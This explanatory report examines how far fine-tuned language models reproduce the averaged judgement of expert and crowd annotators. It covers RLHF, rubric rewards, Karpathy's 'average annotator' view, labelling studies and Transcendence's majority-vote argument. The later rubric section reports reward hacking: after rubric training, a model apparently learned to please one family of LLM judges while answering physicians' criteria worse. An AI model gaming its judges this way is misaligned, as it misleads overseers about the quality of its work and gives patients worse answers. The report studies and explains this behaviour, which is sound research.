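# How well fine-tuned language models stand in for the averaged judgement of human experts

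## Fine-tuning on human annotations and what "the average expert" means

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models, and the companies behind them train them partly on the judgement of annotators, who are paid to write, rate and label answers. Some annotators are crowdworkers who take short tasks online; others are doctors, lawyers or mathematicians. Some researchers and companies already use a model in place of a group of human judges. Whether its answer can safely be taken for the one its annotators would have given on average depends on how training uses their judgement and on which of several meanings of "average" is intended.

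### From base model to assistant

Every assistant begins with pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the text for Claude Opus 5 came to more than 10 trillion tokens, from web crawls, public and licensed datasets, physical texts that the company acquired, and the output of other models. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with a question about the capital of Germany. A base model already contains a great deal of human opinion, expert and otherwise,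 but as a spread of likely continuations. Its training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, which Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives as June 2026 for that model.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. People contribute their judgement to it by writing answers for the model to imitate, comparing answers, and writing rubrics.

Imitation is the simplest form of fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and keeps training the model to predict the next token, but computes the loss only on the answer's tokens. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 precursor to ChatGPT, needed on the order of 10,000 such examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, used about a million, and Lambert describes that set as primarily synthetic, drawn from models such as GPT-4o. A recent assistant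 may well be imitating another assistant's answers instead of a person's.

Comparisons exploit the fact that people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score r. The usual assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, ties scores to choices:

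P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 60% of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41; if 90% do, it is about 2.20. A reward model can therefore preserve some information about how divided the annotators were. But according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent deployments discard this information by taking the majority vote on each pair before training, so a 60–40 split is treated the same as a unanimous vote. The standard method also treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

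Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters towards answers that score well. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved, and a larger β holds the model closer to where it began. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. What it rewards is being preferred. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in a pair need not be correct, and sometimes both answers are wrong and the annotator takes the less wrong one.

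Some figures are available on the people who judged outputs for early systems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's report that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI had also selected them for agreement with its own researchers. In one experiment the paper also cites, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In 2026, Anthropic still engages crowdworkers through data platforms for preference selection. These processes do not resemble a panel of specialists voting on a user's question.

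Sometimes a model, rather than a person, chooses between the answers. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more and a model's less than a cent, which explains why developers so often use models for this. As a rule of thumb, he says that human data are noisy with little bias, while model feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. Bias here means the part of an error that repeats from one judgement to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Averaging over many judges reduces the variance but not the bias, and much of the later argument depends on this.

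Rubrics are the newest of the three. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, often with weights. An LLM judge (a language model that scores output in place of a human rater) determines which criteria an answer meets. If the weights are 5, 3 and 1, an answer that meets the first and last criteria might earn a reward of 6/9, or 0.67. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no program can check the answer.

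Rubrics also give specialists their most direct influence. Six domain experts wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), three in travel planning and three in research and academic writing. They were told to make each item a single assertion with an explicit condition for passing. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes/no criteria each. But experts are expensive here too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found human-written rubrics in medicine and science so scarce that it used OpenAI models to write 7 to 20 items per prompt from reference answers. *JudgmentBench* notes that much of this work assumes model-written rubrics are about as informative as an expert's.

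Even an expert's rubric reflects one person's idea of what matters. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which used rubrics for evaluation rather than training, had three people trained in grading business-school cases each write their own rubrics and score the same answers. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and on one case the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The sample was small (ten assignments), but it suggests that a model trained with a single rubric per prompt learns the standards of the rubric's author rather than the average of the profession's.

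Another kind of post-training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, does not imitate human opinion, because a program does the scoring. If the problem is to sum all primes below 20, the answer 77 earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. For code, the program runs tests. The model produces several answers to each of many problems, the algorithm moves it towards the correct ones, and the cycle repeats. A correct answer can earn the full reward even if every annotator would have got the problem wrong. People still choose the problems, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that checking correctness leaves open what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes checkable rewards as reliable but restricted to outcomes that a machine can check, and preference rewards as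 broadly applicable but opaque.

Current assistants mix all of these. In several 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialist models by imitation and reinforcement learning, then merge their skills into one model. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3. An outsider cannot tell how much of a given answer comes from web text, annotators, another model or a checking program.

Fine-tuning a model on expert labels for one task is different from training a general assistant. Suppose fifty radiologists each label the same thousand written reports as urgent or not, and a hospital trains a model to predict their labels on new reports. Here the panel (a defined group of people who judge the same items independently) is known, the question stays the same, and anyone can compare the model's output with the panel's labels. A general assistant usually has no such panel. If it agrees with experts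 on a new question, it has generalised from other questions and other people, and success in the radiology case is no evidence that it can do this.

### Four things an "average" can be

If 60 of 100 experts agree with a claim in their field, 25 are uncertain and 15 disagree, what should a model standing in for them answer?

The panel mode is the answer that most members choose, here "agree". The answer distribution is the full set of shares, 60/25/15. Calculating the panel mean requires assigning numbers to the answers. With "agree" as 1, "uncertain" as 0.5 and "disagree" as 0, the mean is 0.725, a mild lean towards the claim that none of the 100 experts expressed. Treating "uncertain" as the halfway point is a choice. The true answer is the one that matches the facts, and the 15 who disagree may be right.

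A model that always answers "agree" matches the mode perfectly. To see how badly it does on the distribution one needs a measure. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For this model it is

½ × (|1 − 0.60| + |0 − 0.25| + |0 − 0.15|) = 0.40

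which means that 40% of its answers would have to change before its spread looked like the panel's. Other models can fail in other ways on the same item:

| The model's answers (agree / uncertain / disagree) | Matches the mode | Error on the mean | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | yes | 0.275 | 0.40 |
| 72.5 / 0 / 27.5 | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| 81 / 14 / 5 | yes | 0.15 | 0.21 |
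| 60 / 25 / 15 | yes | 0 | 0 |

All four rows get the mode right, so a test that checks only the most common answer would score them equally. The second row also gets the mean exactly right, but it leaves out every expert who was uncertain. The third row shows the output of a model that has learned the panel's shares perfectly but is sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution of a model's answers; at 0.5, each share is squared and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. At a temperature near zero, the same model would answer "agree" every time, so a user may see only the mode even when the model has learned the whole distribution.

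The training data and loss determine which of the four a single-task model learns. If its trainers use every expert's vote, or the shares themselves, the usual loss (cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is the panel's share for an answer and q is the model's probability for it) is lowest when q equals p, so training pushes the model toward the distribution. If they first reduce the votes to a majority label, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "agree". Training with squared error on numerical ratings pushes the model toward the mean, and training on an answer key, where one exists, pushes it toward the truth.

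Researchers disagree about which of these targets is right. Majority labels make sense if the experts are all judging the same fact and differ only through random error. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where the uncertainty is genuine, there is no better target than the distribution itself. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers some support for this. Its statistical analysis of a task in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another found that disagreement came largely from stable habits of particular annotators, not random slips. But annotators also make plain mistakes, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) objects that many who work with distributions fail to separate error from acceptable disagreement. The distribution may be all there is to know about how to read an ambiguous sentence, but it is only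 evidence about whether a drug lowers mortality, since the drug's effect doesn't depend on what the experts think.

Three more measures recur in the studies that follow. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together across items, on a scale from −1 to 1. Mean squared error is the average, over items, of the squared gap between the model's number and the panel's. Correlation can be perfect even when every prediction is wrong. For example, a model that puts every panel mean exactly 0.2 too high has a correlation of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.04. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right, so about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct.

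Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often claims are true, and it is easily confused with agreement with the experts. Suppose 60% of experts accept each of 100 claims, and 90 of the claims are true. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every claim matches expert opinion exactly but is badly underconfident. Assigning 90% to every claim would make it well calibrated, but its confidence would no longer match the share of experts who accept each claim.

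### Three views of the trained assistant

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested that asking an assistant a question amounts to asking the average annotator behind its training data. If so, its answers would be about as good as, and no better than, those of the people the developer hired for that kind of question.

Others hold that a model can judge better than any of the people who trained it. According to *Transcendence* (2024), sampling at low temperature works as a majority vote among the experts and can beat the best of them. Training on checkable answers is another mechanism, and it doesn't require any expert's opinion.

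The remaining view is that preference training distorts the average. Fitting one score to annotators who disagree combines their preferences in much the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count. Optimising the model strongly for that score can then shift a 60/25/15 split towards a single answer.

The three views differ partly in their targets. The average-annotator view is mostly about the mean and the mode, the better-than-its-teachers view about the true answer, and the distortion view about the distribution, so two of them can hold for the same model on the same question. The rest of the disagreement is empirical. Pooling annotators' answers helps if their errors are mostly variance, but if they are mostly bias, pooling passes it on. The views also imply different predictions about the spread of human answers after training, and about questions that are contested or too recent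 for the training text to cover.

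## The view that asking an assistant is asking its average annotator

On 29 November 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had also led AI work at Tesla, objected on social media to the way people talk about "asking an AI". Somebody had suggested asking one how to run the government. Karpathy replied that anyone who does this is asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler", or annotator in this report's terms. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted the reply on his weblog.

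### What Karpathy claimed

His example was a request for the top ten sights in Amsterdam. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, the assistant bases its list on those that annotators wrote for similar questions. If the training set has nothing on the question, the model produces an answer statistically similar to those in the set. Fine-tuning changes the style of the answers and leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place, so the sights may come from the web while the annotators determine what a good list looks like. The claim can therefore hold even for a question that no annotator has seen.

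Annotators also follow written rules. Karpathy said that someone asking an assistant how to run a government might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" $10 to answer in 30 minutes, with some research, while following 100 pages of the company's instructions. He said assistants call a controversial matter "a debated question" because companies tell annotators to write that way.

An instruction that all annotators follow shifts their answers in the same direction, creating a bias that pooling can't remove. On a controversial question, Mary's answer may be closer to the view of whoever wrote the 100 pages of instructions than to the mean of what she and her colleagues privately think. A model that has learned the distribution of annotators' answers gives the answer of one annotator picked at random or, at a low temperature, the most common answer, so "typical annotator" would be more accurate than "average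 annotator".

Karpathy himself qualified the claim as true "roughly speaking (and today)", in a passage reproduced in the blog entry *Wisdom of the crowds, or lowest common denominator?*, and added that the result could still be very useful. Companies hire specialists for specialised subjects, such as physicians for medical questions and mathematicians for mathematics, of whom he gave Terence Tao as an example. Even then, The Decoder reports, he did not expect expert-level answers to everything, because the model may lack the knowledge or reasoning behind the expert's example.

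The other qualification is that annotators no longer set the limit when there is an objective criterion of success, because a model can then learn from results. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had such a criterion because it either won or lost each game. Karpathy regards reinforcement learning from human feedback as a stopgap because it lacks one. In an October 2025 interview that Willison quoted, he still emphasized imitation, calling language models "ghosts" that come from imitating humans and the data they have put on the internet. Those humans are a broader group than the paid annotators of the 2024 post.

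### The annotators behind InstructGPT

For most assistants, nobody outside the company knows who the annotators are. InstructGPT is an exception, because the paper that introduced it, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes its annotators in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey, which is the source of the nationality and age figures in the previous section. Of the respondents, about 53% gave an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 37% gave a master's degree, and none had a doctorate. They were educated generalists, roughly as Karpathy's description suggests.

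The annotators who supplied the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, which had supplied no training data and had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Choosing at random between two answers would give 50%. If all the comparisons were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each annotator sided with the majority about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. On this rough calculation, about one training label in six was a choice most annotators would have disagreed with, and nobody averaged the labels before training. Any averaging happened inside the reward model, as it fitted one score to the choices of different people on different prompts.

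An earlier OpenAI project shows how much averaging could have added. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single annotators agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons between summaries, and the most common label among three annotators agreed with them on 77%. If annotators and researchers all erred independently and at the same rate, the second figure would be about 78%. So most of this disagreement looks like variance, which pooling reduces, although mistakes that annotators and researchers shared would not show up in these figures.

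InstructGPT is also an early example of Karpathy's point about instructions. One prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that nobody could predict this accurately, because too many factors were involved, and listed the pumpkin's destruction last among the possible outcomes. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, which may have led the annotators to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn that preference. The researchers acknowledge that their own preferences shaped the model along with the annotators', since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

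The paper also reports that InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, which fits the claim less well. Both made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data, and the researchers generally told annotators to skip items outside their expertise. A Filipino or American contractor who speaks no Swahili would not have answered in Swahili, even after 30 minutes of research. In these cases, the annotators taught the model to do what the user asked, but its ability to do it came from pretraining.

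### What happens when the annotators change

If asking an assistant is asking its average annotator, then changing the annotators should make the assistant resemble the new ones. Outsiders can't test this on ChatGPT or Claude, but they can test it on a single task where they know who supplied the labels and can compare the result with an expert standard.

*Improving hate speech detection with large language models* (Umansky, Kubli and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a direct test. Five groups labelled the same 494 German-language comments from two Swiss newspapers: 3 trained research assistants, 107 activists from a women's rights organisation, 24 citizen scientists, and crowdworkers from the platforms Prolific (53 people) and Appen (17). Each group's answer was the majority of three labels. Three of the researchers decided the reference labels. They agreed on close to 80% of the comments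 when working separately, and discussed the rest until they reached consensus. The team then fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each on 100 or 250 comments labelled by a single group.

They scored both people and models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful comments that the judge flags). A perfect score is 1.

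| | Harmful or not | Hateful, toxic or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best result after fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Before any fine-tuning, the model matched or beat every group except the research assistants. It caught 226 of the 238 harmful comments, but it also flagged 106 harmless ones. Only fine-tuning on the research assistants' labels improved it consistently, mostly by reducing false alarms, and the best tuned version matched the research assistants. With fewer than 500 comments, gaps of a few hundredths are uncertain.

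Among the weaker groups, the activists rarely flagged a harmless comment but missed many harmful ones. A model fine-tuned on their labels shifted the same way, with higher precision, lower recall and worse overall performance than before. The citizen scientists agreed with each other less than the activists did, and their labels hardly changed the model. Umansky and colleagues attribute this to what the model had already learned in pretraining. Another plausible explanation is that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model what annotators do consistently, so it picks up a group's shared bias but few of its scattered mistakes. If so, the average-annotator view is right about bias but overestimates the harm from inconsistent labels.

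*Fine-tuned Large Language Models Can Replicate Expert Coding Better than Trained Coders* tested whether a model can learn expertise that ordinary annotators lack. The task was to decide whether statements on trade policy by American interest groups convey information about the policy or appeal to something else, such as ideology or an endorsement. The lead author and two extensively trained undergraduates each sorted 100 paragraphs a week into eight overlapping categories, and the three met weekly to settle their differences. The 3,192 paragraphs took them 390 hours. The researchers fine-tuned several models on 1,692 of the paragraphs and tested them on another 1,000.

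The models were compared with better human coders than usual. Five freelancers, the best of eight the researchers had trained, coded the test paragraphs with the full codebook and detailed feedback. Ten crowdworkers who had done well on a screening test coded them with shorter instructions. A majority vote was more accurate than any single coder, but still almost 5 percentage points less accurate than the weakest of the fine-tuned large models. GPT-4 without fine-tuning ranked somewhere among the individual freelancers. So the fine-tuned models matched the labels of the people who had coded their training data more closely than other people did, even those using the same codebook.

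Three other political scientists coded 202 of the test paragraphs afresh, and the tuned model again came closer to them than the freelancers did, whether singly or by majority vote. This suggests that the models hadn't merely picked up the quirks of one small team. But both teams used the same codebook, so a slant in it would have gone unnoticed, much as one in Karpathy's 100 pages would. And because the experts discussed every disagreement until they settled on a single label, the study doesn't show whether a model would reproduce the judgements of a profession that remains divided.

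These two studies tested models on the same kind of item they were trained on, but a general assistant mostly has to answer questions its experts never saw. A large legal study, *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), is informative here. It turned two scholarly databases of US court decisions into 260 classification tasks, such as whether a Supreme Court opinion overruled one of the Court's own precedents. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, on all of the tasks, and it reached 87% accuracy on cases it had not seen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best commercial model they tried in early 2025, reached 78%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 40%. On seven of the ten tasks they examined individually, a few hundred labelled examples were enough to match or beat Claude.

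The researchers then trained a similar model on the appeals-court tasks alone and tested it on the Supreme Court ones. Its accuracy rose by as much as 18.8 points, so some of what it had learned carried over. With further training the gain shrank to 11.3 points, leaving the model at 51.6%, against 82.4% for the one that had also trained on Supreme Court tasks. The two courts' tasks partly overlap, so this was a fairly easy test. If the same holds for assistants, an assistant that answers by analogy may resemble its experts much less than one whose experts dealt with that kind of question. Even the best Lawma model did not match the rate at which human coders agree with each other.

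Newer commercial models would presumably do better on these tasks without fine-tuning, but expert labels still give an advantage. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes a model that learned from high-quality human annotations to pick out what an investor would find relevant and interesting to read. It beat every frontier model the company tested, at a fraction of their cost. The company is reporting on its own product, but its result is consistent with the academic studies.

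### Results that no annotator supplied

The tasks discussed so far use human judgement as the standard, so a model could at best match it. Training does not need that standard when a program can check the answer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature from 凤凰网, describes software engineering as the early exception to the limits of training on human ratings.

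Mathematics now offers a clearer case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. But no annotator could have put this proof into a training set, because nobody had one. The most common answer in a poll of number theorists a month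 earlier would have been that they didn't know how to prove the hypothesis.

The proof rules out the idea that an assistant can give only what its annotators could have written. It doesn't show which stage of Claude's training made it possible, and pretraining must have supplied much known mathematics. Some researchers think even pure imitation can exceed the people imitated, through something like a majority vote inside the model, but a checking program makes that argument unnecessary. Karpathy was right to qualify his description with "today", because for mathematics and much of programming it was already becoming outdated when he wrote it.

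### Judgement that no program can check

Most professional work has no such test. As 凤凰网 points out, there is no objective test of whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. AI companies have tried to create the missing tests by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work consists of. Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that recruits these professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

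The feature follows a woman identified as Katya, who had moved from journalism to content marketing before losing her work to ChatGPT. On her first Mercor project, she joined several hundred people who wrote questions that users might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and reviewers checked the results. Managers never told her whose model she was training. Apart from the list of criteria, this process is very close to what Karpathy described.

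Annotators like Mary now cost more, however. Her $10 for half an hour comes to $20 an hour, while Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an advertisement for a project with a leading AI laboratory, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants need either a master's degree, in progress or recently finished, or a bachelor's degree from a prestigious institution and two to three years' experience. Specialists can earn much more, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported in October 2026 that pay varies widely between experts. So if the average-annotator view holds for a legal question, the relevant average may be over lawyers. Karpathy's own example, how to run a government, is also a question of judgement, as are the policy questions on which panels of economists vote.

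But experts influence a model less directly by writing rubrics than by writing answers for it to imitate, since a language model applies their criteria and other models often write or adapt them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) treats HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, as the ceiling for quality, but too expensive for others to repeat. Later projects therefore reuse expert criteria across questions. Health-SCORE, which the survey describes, groups them into a general library and selects those that suit each new question. *APTER* (2026) derives the rubric for each question from a reusable framework of expert criteria, and experts help calibrate the results.

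When the small model in *Autorubric* was trained on expert-curated criteria, its average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before declining. It improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about content and facts. This fits Karpathy's account, in which fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of answering.

*Rubricon* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with machine-written rubrics, then scored it on 500 other prompts with expert-written rubrics. Its machine-written rubrics led to higher scores than a rival method's at every checkpoint, so better machine-written criteria can bring a model closer to what experts ask for. However, the same language model acted as judge in training and in the final test, so any bias in the judge that the trained model had learned to exploit would have raised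 its scores in both.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning against rubrics, a model gained 17.7 points on coverage and lost 8.2 on criteria written by physicians, according to a judge from the same family as the one that had supplied the training rewards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from another family, gave it a gain of only 5.5 points and a loss of 28.1. The share of the physicians' criteria that the related judge accepted and DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% afterwards. The model had apparently become better at satisfying one family of judges but worse at doing what the physicians asked. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes the general danger that, once a rubric serves as the reward, the model will aim for the rubric's defects. A patient who asks an assistant trained this way a medical question may therefore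 get an answer shaped by another language model's interpretation of the average physician's criteria.

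## The view that a model can judge better than the people who trained it

Psychologists found by 1970 that a formula fitted to one person's judgements can be more accurate than that person. More recent work suggests that something similar can happen when a language model imitates many people at once. This goes further than the average-annotator view, which holds that a model that learns from human judgement can be about as good as the people who supplied it.

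### A formula that beats its own judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 questionnaire scores per patient to rate 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings. The formulas made no use of the patients' actual diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 predicted those diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists.

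The gain is small, but it also appears in patients who weren't used to fit the formulas. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the clinicians 79% of the time.

A tired or distracted psychologist may rate two identical patients differently, which a formula never does. On the other hand, a formula loses any sound judgement that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

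accuracy of the judge = G × R_e × R_s + remainder

accuracy of the formula = G × R_e

R_e is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, G is the correlation between that sum and the judge's formula, and R_s measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the formula. The remainder is the accuracy that comes from sound judgement the formula doesn't capture. On average R_e was 0.46, G was 0.68 and R_s was 0.77, so the formula's accuracy was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy was 0.31 × 0.77, or about 0.24, plus a remainder of about 0.05. The formula's perfect consistency therefore added about 0.07, but about 0.05 of that only made up for the lost judgement.

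Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to that average lowered the correlation to 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But the best single psychologist reached 0.39, and a statistical formula based on actual diagnoses reached 0.44, so removing people's inconsistency helped less than learning from the right answers.

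Later studies mostly repeated Goldberg's result. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers 52 tasks, including weather forecasts and bankruptcy predictions, and the formula was more accurate than the judge in 42 of them. The mean gain in correlation was 0.07 overall, 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between experts and novices may be due to chance, but it would make sense if experts are more consistent to begin with.

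The result is less certain for judgements about language. Eijsbroek (2023), in *A Comparison of the Assessments from a Person and the Person's AI–Model*, used AI-based language analysis to model each of three people who assessed words and texts. The study compared each person and their model with the mean assessment of several people. The models had no advantage over the people they modelled on single words or on the full set of texts, and a small advantage on the 23 texts of at least 50 words.

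A formula can also beat human judges without learning anything from them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes a university's attempt to predict how its faculty would later rate graduate students. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, while an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and a measure of selectivity had a correlation of 0.48. Some of the success of Goldberg's formulas may likewise come from how well simple sums work on such tasks, rather than from the psychologists' knowledge.

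### How imitation can work as a vote

A language model learns from many people, and the mathematics in *Transcendence* shows what it can gain from them. Suppose that k experts are equally likely to have answered any question in the training data, and let f_i(y | x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model that minimises the cross-entropy loss, with unlimited data, learns the average of their distributions:

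f(y | x) = (1/k) × [f_1(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]

The average-annotator view is provably true when the model answers by sampling from this distribution at a temperature of 1. The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. For example, a model trained on three experts who are right on 90%, 70% and 50% of questions would be right on 70%.

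Lowering the temperature changes the result, because the model then gives the experts' most common answer. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three voters therefore reach 78%, and five reach 84%. But a vote doesn't always beat the best voter. If three experts are right on 90%, 70% and 50% of questions, the majority is right on 80%, which is above their average but below the best expert's 90%. *Transcendence* proves that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if the experts' most common answer does.

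The researchers tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill. Using about a billion games from the website Lichess, they trained small models to predict the next move from the moves so far, written as text. The training data did not include the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. With the temperature close to zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

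Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder. If they all blunder differently, the good move remains the most common one, and a model that always chooses the most common move avoids many of their blunders.

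The third model did not outperform the players whose games it was trained on. The researchers attribute this to less diverse data. In positions common enough to compare, stronger players' moves varied less. They suggest that one can think of a 1000-rated player as a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but can't think of a 1500-rated player as a 2000-rated player who does the same. Most of the better players probably lacked the same skills, so pooling their moves couldn't supply them.

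Averaging may bring smaller gains with specialists than with crowdworkers, because people who went through the same training and follow the same guidelines have fewer individual quirks to average out. AI companies may reduce this variety further by choosing annotators who agree, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

*Transcendence* also reports that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, so the effect isn't confined to chess. But the paper states that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Its theory leaves out reinforcement learning, which changes the distribution the model samples from.

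### When experts make the same mistake

The calculation for three and five voters assumed that judges err independently, but experts often don't. Suppose all the judges get the same fifth of the questions wrong, and each is right on 87.5% of the others. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many judges vote.

| Judges voting | Independent mistakes | One question in five fools everybody |
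|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 80% |

The two cases are hard to tell apart with only three voters, so a small panel is unlikely to reveal a shared mistake. Voting can even make the answers worse. If 60% of experts hold a misconception, a model at temperature 1 gives the right answer 40% of the time, but the same model at a temperature near zero never does, because it picks the majority's answer.

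The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser raised this objection in 1965. In a passage Goldberg quotes, they warned that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a model of those judges will use it badly too. Something similar happened in the Swiss study of hate speech, where the activists tended to miss harmful comments and a model fine-tuned on their labels did the same.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a vote is only one of three ways a model can outdo its sources. They call these denoising, selection and generalisation. To study all three, they built a large network of facts about invented people and places, which no model could know from pretraining, and had simulated experts write about it. Each expert believed some true facts and, in the first two experiments, some false ones. They then trained small language models on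 the experts' texts and tested how well the models completed facts.

Denoising is another case of majority voting. In this experiment, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at a temperature of 1. It could succeed with such poor experts because their wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities. If 20 out of 100 people give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than five votes, the right answer wins.

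Selection works even where most people share a mistake, as long as those who know better do most of the writing. Imagine a lawyer and a doctor who are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and on 50% in the other's. On an equal mix of questions each scores 70%. Now suppose each writes 90% of the training answers in their own field and 10% in the other's. A model that imitates these answers, even at temperature 1, is right on

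0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

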